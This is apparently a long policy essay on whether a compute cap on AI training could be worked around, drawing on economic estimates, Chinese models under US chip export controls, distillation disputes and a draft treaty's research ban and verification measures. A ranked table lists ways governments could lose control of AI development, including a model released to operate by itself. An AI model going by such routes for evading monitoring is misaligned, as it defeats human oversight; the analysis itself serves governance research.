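A developer that is short of compute could hire more researchers to design better experiments. Economists measure how well one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and if it is below 1 they are complements, so a shortage of either holds back the work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024:

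ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which makes researchers and compute good substitutes. If the two inputs carried equal weight at the start, ten times as many researchers with the same compute would produce about 4.6 times as much research effort.

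Another version of the estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current AI model. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages because AI models grew so quickly. This version gives σ = −0.10. The economic model rules out a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, even ten times as many researchers would achieve nothing extra without more experiments.

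Twenty-seven observations are too few to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. They warn that if the true ratio changed much over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

Even in the pessimistic version, a cap on individual runs would not necessarily hold research back. That version assumes that the number of experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute of its largest model. A company with 10²⁶ FLOP for research and a largest run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP can run only a fifth of one full-size experiment. If a cap reduced the largest run to 10²⁴ FLOP, the same research compute would be enough for 100 full-size experiments. The company could much more thoroughly test methods for the models it was still allowed to train. A limit on total research compute,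 such as the one Larsen and Dean propose, would not have this effect.

### AI systems that do research

Developers could also use AI systems to get more research done. They would still have their existing large models under a cap on new training, and could use the chips they had reserved for large training runs to run those models as researchers and carry out experiments.

By mid-2026 AI systems were doing a substantial amount of this work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but a rise this large is still some evidence that AI is contributing.

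Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI would make AI progress speed up by itself, with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. This is close to the situation under a cap. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per capability point × capability points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

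They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year. They put the last quantity at 6.5, measuring capability on an Epoch AI index. Each additional point would therefore have to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

They estimated the actual figure roughly from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. Even this is below the threshold, and they consider the fourfold figure exaggerated. But the survey dates from spring 2026, and they expect the gain per point to be rising, so the estimate may already be too low.

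Automated AI researchers need compute to run and more for their experiments. If ideas and experiments are strong complements, a company with a million AI researchers would still be limited by how many experiments its chips could run. The researchers can also run out of good ideas. Cunningham and colleagues report that when METR had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per attempt. Human researchers' gains diminished more slowly. Automated research would probably speed up the search for improvements that are quick to test, such as more efficient code, before it did much to help find an advance as important as the transformer.

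A long cap would also change which methods people and AI systems look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many methods suited to large runs because developers kept making runs larger. If everyone expected runs to stay small, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well at that size, as some university laboratories already do. The degree to which past algorithmic progress depended on scale would then be a poor guide to progress under a cap.

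### The overhang argument

Some critics of a compute cap argue that it would create an overhang, meaning stored-up progress that arrives all at once when the cap ends. The first large training run afterward could combine years of better methods with all the chips companies had bought in the meantime. AI would then improve much more suddenly than without the cap, leaving less time to test each new model and respond to its dangers.

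The effect of a compute cap on algorithmic progress depends on how algorithms and compute combine. Cunningham and colleagues contrast two formulas, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, both in invented units. In the conventional formula, capability is A × T, so a better algorithm raises capability by the same proportion at every scale. In an extreme version of scale dependence, capability is min(A, T) × T, so once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing unless compute also grows.

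| Stage | A | T | Capability if gains are equal at every scale | Capability if gains need scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap begins | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cap about to end | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| First large run afterwards | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

If algorithmic gains are equal at every scale, capability rises tenfold during the cap and another tenfold when it ends. If the gains appear only at larger scales, capability does not rise during the cap but jumps 100-fold when it ends. Evidence that gains depend on scale therefore suggests both that a cap would be effective and that ending it suddenly would be more dangerous. Forethought makes the related point that a single algorithm that would save a factor of 3 if found today might save a factor of 100 if found later, when runs are larger.

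Supporters of a cap can reply that the jump would only take AI to a level it would have reached sooner without one (1,000,000 in the example). The world would lose experience with the intermediate models but gain years to prepare. This reply fails if the cap leads researchers to highly efficient methods they would otherwise have missed and those methods also work in large runs, because AI could then end up more capable than it would have been without a cap. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to look for such methods, which makes this outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out.

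The table also assumes that researchers keep improving algorithms they can't yet use. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers under a compute constraint would have no incentive to develop methods for large runs and could not check whether those methods worked. If A stayed at 100 throughout the cap, the first large run would reach only 100,000 under either formula, a tenfold jump. Researchers who expected the cap to end soon would have more reason to prepare for large runs, so a short or unstable cap could create more overhang per year than one everyone expected to last.

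Some methods would also fail in the first large run because nobody had tried them together at that size. This would probably delay the jump by months rather than prevent it.

Governments could reduce the jump by raising the cap in stages and testing the new models at each stage, but only if they still agree when the cap ends. If the agreement collapsed, the chips would already be in place, and each developer would have a reason to start the largest training run it could before its rivals did.

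## What happened when chip controls limited Chinese AI developers?

No country has tried a compute cap, so the closest real case is China, where US export controls have limited AI developers' access to advanced chips since October 2022. Those developers have still produced models that trail the best American ones by only months.

### What the United States restricted

The October 2022 rules, which also covered supercomputers, stopped companies from selling China the fastest AI chips without a licence. The official purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance. The limit depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links, and sold it legally in China. The Commerce Department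 restricted the H800 in October 2023, but Chinese developers had already bought many.

Policy has loosened as well as tightened. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The newest chips stayed off limits, and in May 2026 the department told exporters that they also needed a licence to sell them to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments* describes this as closing a possible loophole that the department had opened a year earlier, though a spokesperson quoted by Quartz (2026) said the requirement dated from 2023.

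The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers rented computing. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at half their rated speed for 100 days, that many chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is close to what DeepSeek used to train V3 and three times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose.

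### Doing more with the same compute

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 a month later. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips and put the cost of the final run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each token. Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × active parameters × training tokens, which for V3 is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same run would have needed about 18 times as much compute if the model had used every parameter for each token.

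DeepSeek's engineers also rewrote low-level code so the chips could exchange data while calculating, which made up for much of the H800's slow links. They trained partly with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. Neither change reduced the number of operations, so neither would help much under a cap on operations.

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several later models and scored them on an index that combines many benchmarks. Some of the compute estimates, particularly those for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max, are speculative.

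| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | Alibaba, China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
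| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba, China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot, China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Between R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the score rose by about six points with almost no increase in compute. Developers under a compute cap would have to rely on this kind of progress, so the rise is some of the most direct evidence that capabilities would keep improving under a cap. It does not show where the improvement came from, and distillation may account for part of it.

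There is good evidence on what the Chinese models of 2026 cost to run. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in cost. V4 was more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Low running costs matter to companies short of chips because serving customers uses the same hardware as research.

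### Chinese, rented and smuggled chips

Developers have found chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, easier to use for inference than for large training runs. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei chips, met persistent technical problems and returned to Nvidia chips for training. The November 2026 rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers without US approval to have advanced chips made abroad.

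Renting chips was an easier substitute, because for four years the controls covered shipments but mostly did not cover remote use. A Chinese company could legally train a model on American chips in a Malaysian data centre. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill to stop this, called it "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Under the new rule, data centres that already provide more than the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the rule has had little time to affect anyone.

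The same report describes the main recent case of suspected smuggling, which involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese customers. Singapore confirmed in November 2026 that it had investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia had gone on elsewhere, and Malaysia was also investigating. Neither government had announced that the chips reached China. Smuggling leaves few public records, so outsiders cannot tell how much it eases the shortage, which makes estimates of China's computing capacity uncertain.

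### The dispute over distillation

Distillation gives a developer some of the benefit of compute that another company has already used. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it.

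In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls this distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies accept that distillation is legitimate in itself, but object that the companies got round access restrictions and broke the American developers' terms of use.

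Chinese officials had already answered a similar complaint at talks in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, they defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

The two sides also disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each account suits the people giving it, because the more distillation explains, the more China's progress looks like theft rather than skill.

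The published figures don't establish how much distillation contributed to the companies' models. The agencies allege that the six companies took billions of tokens over about two years. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, so distilled answers cannot have replaced ordinary training data. But post-training needs far less data, and the Shanghai project used only about ten thousand examples. Distillation could therefore explain much of a model's skill at reasoning or programming, but very little of its general knowledge. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation too heavily would leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

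### How far behind are Chinese models?

From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones on Epoch AI's index by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. In April 2026, DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind, based on nine benchmarks, two of which developers could not have seen in advance.

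Part of this difference may come from the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that new models appear at intervals and seldom have identical scores, so an analyst has to choose which date to measure the lag from. Suppose the best American score is 140 in January and 146 in June, and a Chinese model reaches 143 in December. The lag is 11 months from the January model or 6 months from the June one. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives a lag of 8.5 months.

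Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, in tests by the evaluator Arena. Kimi K3 seemed for a time to have ended the American lead, but a model can lead at one skill while trailing at others. In an assessment that summer, CAISI (2026) judged another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but still behind the American frontier.

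The gap looks smaller when expressed as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in spring 2026, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. A small percentage can still represent many months of work, especially on tests where all the leading models score well. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, citing the chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. A lag of four to eight months is a fair summary for 2026, and is not clearly different from the average since 2023.

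The gap in computing power is much larger. GPT-5 used about 15 times as much training compute as a typical leading Chinese model of 2025, and Grok 4 used more than 100 times as much. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China had 15%. This five-to-one ratio is only a rough guide, because those machines were a minority of the world's total and Chinese owners disclose less.

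### Did the shortage make Chinese developers more efficient?

The controls may have backfired by forcing Chinese developers to find efficiency gains that nobody else was looking for. DeepSeek's work on slow links fits this explanation well, since engineers with unrestricted H100s would have had less need for it. The comparison of Alibaba's model with gpt-oss-120b is weaker evidence. Alibaba's model scored about five points higher with the same training compute, but the 95% intervals for the two scores overlap, and OpenAI had no strong reason to make its free model as good as it could.

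Others think the savings would have come without the controls. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly in line with an existing trend of falling costs. He runs a competitor and supports the controls, but Epoch AI's figures are broadly consistent with his claim. The March 2025 version of V3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released nine months earlier, with about an eighth of the estimated compute. That equals a 16-fold efficiency gain in a year, which is fast but within the range of estimates for the whole field. Google researchers had developed mixture-of-experts language models years before the controls. Because DeepSeek published its methods, American companies could apply them with far more chips.

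Chinese developers have mostly emphasised the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had narrower general knowledge because it was trained with less compute, and that the company planned to use more. Scores from the second half of 2025 support this. Alibaba reached 145 in July, and Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 all scored about the same later in the year. Over the same period, the top American score rose from 147 (Grok 4) to 154 (Gemini 3 Pro).

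The evidence best supports a combination of the last two views. Chinese developers benefited from general improvements in methods, added some of their own, and remained short of compute at the frontier. The controls probably affected which problems their engineers worked on more than the overall rate of progress.

The displacement rate, meaning the share of the delay that substitutes cancelled, can be roughly estimated. Training compute at the frontier had been growing four- to fivefold a year, and estimates of algorithmic progress of 3× to 10× a year are plausible, which gives combined growth of about 13× to 45× a year. A developer with equally good methods but a fifteenth of the compute would then be about nine to twelve months behind. The actual average was seven months, which suggests that distillation and extra efficiency cancelled between a fifth and two-fifths of the delay. Using Grok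 4 instead of GPT-5 as the comparison would raise the rate to between a half and two-thirds. The calculation also attributes the whole compute shortage to the controls, although American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese ones even without the controls.

### Differences from a cap on training

Most of the leading Chinese models of 2025 used three to five times the 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute that Scher and colleagues would allow. They give some idea of what developers can achieve not far above that cap, but Chinese developers worked under different conditions, some more favourable than those under the cap and some less.

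The controls limit how many chips a company has, whereas a training cap would limit how large a run it may conduct. A Chinese developer with scarce chips has to divide them between training, experiments and customers. A company under a cap would keep all its chips and could move them from large runs to permitted work. This would make substitutes much more available than they have been in China, so the displacement rate could be higher.

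The controls also limit Chinese developers but not American ones. American companies went on training larger models, which gave Chinese developers new models to distil from, published methods to adopt, proof that particular capabilities were achievable and a reason to hurry. Under a cap that applied to everyone, developers would have no new, larger models to learn from or compete with. Once smaller models had caught up with the existing large ones, further progress would have to come from new methods and data.

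## Could an agreement limit the substitutes as well?

Governments that expect developers to work around a compute cap could lower the cap as methods improve, restrict research into better methods, or monitor how people use existing models. They could also permit some substitutes and pay for them, to win support for the ban. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes some of each of these measures.

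### Lowering the cap

Under the draft, a technical body would track progress and propose new limits. Developers would have to declare training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The body's staff could ask for copies of these models and test them, so they would learn a good deal about progress. If a run of 10²³ FLOP produced a model as capable as one that had needed 10²⁴ a year earlier, they would know that the same cap now allowed much more capable models.

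The head of this body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, so either could restore the old limit. If the two governments agreed on a schedule of cuts in advance, neither could block them one by one, but they would have to guess how fast methods would improve.

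Lowering the cap would also require governments to monitor smaller computers. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, governments would have to lower the draft's limit of 16 H100 chips for unmonitored clusters to about five after one year and to less than one after three. If it fell tenfold a year, the limit would reach one chip in about 14 months. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor ordinary consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. A falling cap can therefore delay development, but only until the computers that need monitoring are too small to monitor in practice.

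### Article VIII and the case for restricting research

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls limits on large training runs "a solid start", and MIRI's draft adds limits on research. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months.

That is plausible for a cap near the size of today's largest runs, since any better method would then produce a model more capable than the existing ones. It seems too pessimistic for new models trained under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. At plausible rates of progress, those models would take roughly three to six years to match the largest runs of 2025. But developers could also improve existing large models with permitted post-training and more inference compute, so the best systems might still advance within months.

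Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable, or greatly reduce the compute they need
- methods for spreading training over many sites so that it escapes monitoring, or for getting round the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- more powerful or efficient chip designs

The technical body would classify each restricted topic as controlled (legal but monitored) or prohibited. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. The wording is broad enough to cover a company in one country that hires someone in another to operate chips in a third.

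An earlier version, *Article VIII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricted any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The later draft covers only research that would "materially advance" superintelligence or undermine verification, and it explicitly permits work on specific applications such as drug discovery.

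The narrower version is easier to defend but harder to apply, because officials would have to predict what a piece of research might lead to. Indonesia's failed proposal to ban weapons simulation had a similar problem.

### Can anyone verify a research ban?

Research produces ideas and short programs, which are much harder to observe than a data centre. Eight H100s or fewer would have been enough to develop about half of the innovations that Barnett studied. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. In his earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

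Supporters reply that inspectors could watch people instead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical to frontier development. The leading AI conferences attract about 70,000 people. Under their draft, inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and station auditors in companies that used to develop frontier models. The website's version of *Article IX* would also have monitored researchers' whereabouts.

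Scher lists 28 measures and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find secret projects. For known companies, he prefers software that checks their code and reports only possible violations. Another of his measures uses the cap to keep a secret team from scaling up its discoveries. The team might discover a better method on a few chips, but would need far more to train a large model with it. If inspectors reviewed the code for every run on a large monitored cluster, they could refuse any run that used an unfamiliar method. The team could still use the method on hidden chips, so this measure depends on how many chips governments have failed to find.

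A ban could work without catching everyone, because most companies, investors and researchers obey the law. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Without a ban, tenfold yearly progress would close a 1,000-fold gap in three years. If effort fell to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, closing the gap would take 30 years. But the remaining researchers would probably choose the most promising ideas, so progress might slow less than effort. If it fell only with the square root of effort, closing the gap would take about nine and a half years.

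Over a ten-year cap, the displacement rate from better methods would then fall from 0.7 to 0.05 or less. A research ban could therefore be useful even if some people ignored it, unless they were unusually capable or well funded, and a secret government project might be both.

AI systems that can do research weaken the argument about people, because a state could copy them thousands of times instead of recruiting well-known scientists whose absence others might notice. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) offers one partial response, which is to include a ban on accelerating AI research in the rules that developers write for their models. This would do little about openly released models, which users can modify.

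### Science, speech and progress outside training

A research ban would also burden people who do not intend to build superintelligence. A university group may want a cheaper training method for medicine or translation, but others could use it for general-purpose AI. Scher warns that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that unrestricted development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. People who think superintelligence is distant or unlikely will not find this reply persuasive.

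In the United States, a ban on publication would face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat the classification of AI research as a "classic prior restraint", meaning that the government stops speech before it happens. Courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Showing this would be difficult while experts disagree about when, or whether, AI will become catastrophic.

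The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even outside government. Its constitutionality is unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. In the 1990s a federal district court ruled that export licensing had unlawfully restrained the speech of Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program. That case did not reach the Supreme Court either. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI models would have a better chance in court than secrecy rules for research.

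Even if a ban on training research succeeded, a good deal of progress could continue. A coding agent, for example, combines a model with a fairly simple program that lets it open files, run tests and try again. Developers can improve that program, the instructions they give the model and the tools that check its answers without changing the model's parameters. The draft treaty's definition of methods for creating frontier models explicitly excludes prompting and similar techniques. These would be hard to police because they often consist of ordinary text and code.

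These gains probably diminish for any one model, because better instructions cannot supply abilities that the model lacks altogether. Testing instructions also takes inference compute, though far less than a large training run. The gains therefore weaken the claim that a cap would freeze AI more than they weaken the claim that it would delay superintelligence.

The value of a delay depends on who is delayed and when. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Lifland and colleagues add that time is most valuable late in AI development, when AI is more dangerous and can help more with safety research. They criticise their own proposal for fixed shares of compute because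 most of the delay it produces comes earlier.

### Monitoring inference

Scher and colleagues designed their draft for a world without dangerous models, in which companies could keep running their existing models. In August 2025, they judged that existing AI did not seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence through inference alone. By mid-2026, however, AI systems were doing a substantial amount of the leading companies' research. *The Closing Window* counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. By that definition, some existing models may already require the stricter controls.

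Inspectors could apply those controls by scanning what users ask and what models answer, or by letting chips run only approved models. AI companies already scan for some prohibited uses. Scher thinks adding AI research to those uses would be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that the scanning covers everything would be much harder.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it, so governments would have to monitor far smaller clusters. Ordering a company to delete the model would not be enough, because nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy is gone. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and developers make many copies during training.

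A milder rule from Lifland and colleagues would let companies use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers could use newer models for other purposes. The rule would slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next, but auditors would still have to distinguish AI research from other uses.

*The Closing Window* ranks 15 ways of losing control over AI development by how easily governments could recover.

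| Chance of reversal | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Chip owners defeat the monitoring; AI companies gain too much influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; developers learn to train across many small sites; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes |
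| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; new kinds of AI or inference scaling make training limits ineffective; someone develops a dangerous model, releases one, or releases one that can operate by itself |

The ranking is Barnett's judgement, but there is a good reason for most of it. A government can repair a monitoring system or change its mind about inspections, but it can't recall a model that thousands have downloaded or make people forget a published method. Better algorithms and heavier inference, the main substitutes for large training runs, are both in the bottom row. If the ranking is right, a government that is unsure whether it will ever want a cap loses more by leaving these substitutes until later than by postponing decisions about enforcement.

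### Paying for permitted work

The nuclear powers instead supported some substitutes. In 1995 President Clinton made a funded stewardship programme a condition of accepting the test ban, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had earlier offered most states access to nuclear energy if they gave up nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could likewise let companies keep selling existing models and pay them to do safety research. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including some above the cap.

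Such a bargain helps when the permitted work meets the needs of the ban's opponents without providing much of what the ban forbids. Stewardship did this fairly well because it was much better at maintaining existing weapons than at supporting unfamiliar designs. Safety research is harder to separate from the work a cap is meant to stop. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and a team that studies how models reason may learn how to make them reason better.

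Lifland and colleagues expect most research to mix safety and capabilities. In their model, a company spends 25% of its compute on safety and 5% on capabilities, and they assume that the safety work advances capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capabilities would. On that assumption, subsidising safety doubles the effective capabilities effort to 10%. If three-fifths of the safety work carried over to capabilities instead of one-fifth, the effective effort would be 20%, four times what the rule appears to allow.

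They would therefore start with a safety requirement of about 5% and raise it only if the required work produced little progress in capabilities. Their publication rule gives companies less reason to disguise product development as safety work. But a company might then keep its best code out of the safety experiments, which would make those experiments less relevant to its real models.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A takes openness further by having governments let each other see all AI research, as *Total research transparency would be nice* explains. This would make violations easier to spot, but it would also spread efficient methods, which Scher wants to keep secret to hinder covert projects. Full openness therefore suits an agreement better if nearly all the chips can be located.

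Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 after the Soviet Union collapsed, supported former weapons scientists in peaceful work so that they would be less likely to help other countries build weapons. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for AI researchers who lose their jobs under a ban. Stewardship, by contrast, deliberately kept weapons teams together and their skills current. A cap meant to last for decades would be safer if many frontier teams moved to medicine or robotics, but under a two-year cap, governments might need them to stay and work on safety.

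### How much cheating is tolerable?

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that verifiability could decide whether an agreement on AI is politically possible. But instruments alone can't determine whether verification is good enough. Daley illustrates this with the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Each number reflected how much remaining doubt a government was willing to accept, not a seismologist's calculation.

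Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance each year of finding a secret AI project. If the project takes four years, they have a 76% chance of finding it before it finishes. If better algorithms cut the time to one year, that chance falls to 30%, even though inspections are just as effective each year. Engineers can estimate these odds, but governments have to decide whether to accept them.

Opponents can use this uncertainty to block an agreement. In the test-ban debates, some opponents assumed the most favourable conditions for muffling an underground explosion and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject a ban. Supporters emphasised how difficult the method was and what a state would risk if caught. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, where opponents could present every imaginable evasion as proof that a limit cannot be verified.

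More monitoring may not settle the dispute. Records that show whether a training run was legal can also reveal how a company works or how much computing power a state could mobilise in a crisis. A state that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access. Daley suggests that, before they negotiate, governments jointly test what monitoring systems can detect and what sensitive information they reveal. Scientists spent two decades on similar preparations for the CTBT's monitoring network, and he thinks there would be far less time for AI.

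Daley considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare and monitor large training runs, without capping them, so that each side had warning of what the other was doing. A research ban requires much more confidence, because inspectors would have to establish that small groups were not working on prohibited ideas. Governments that insisted on near-certainty would need intrusive surveillance of scientists, and perhaps of ordinary computers. Governments that could tolerate some secret research could rely more on whistleblowers and on checking the large runs where a new method would be most useful.
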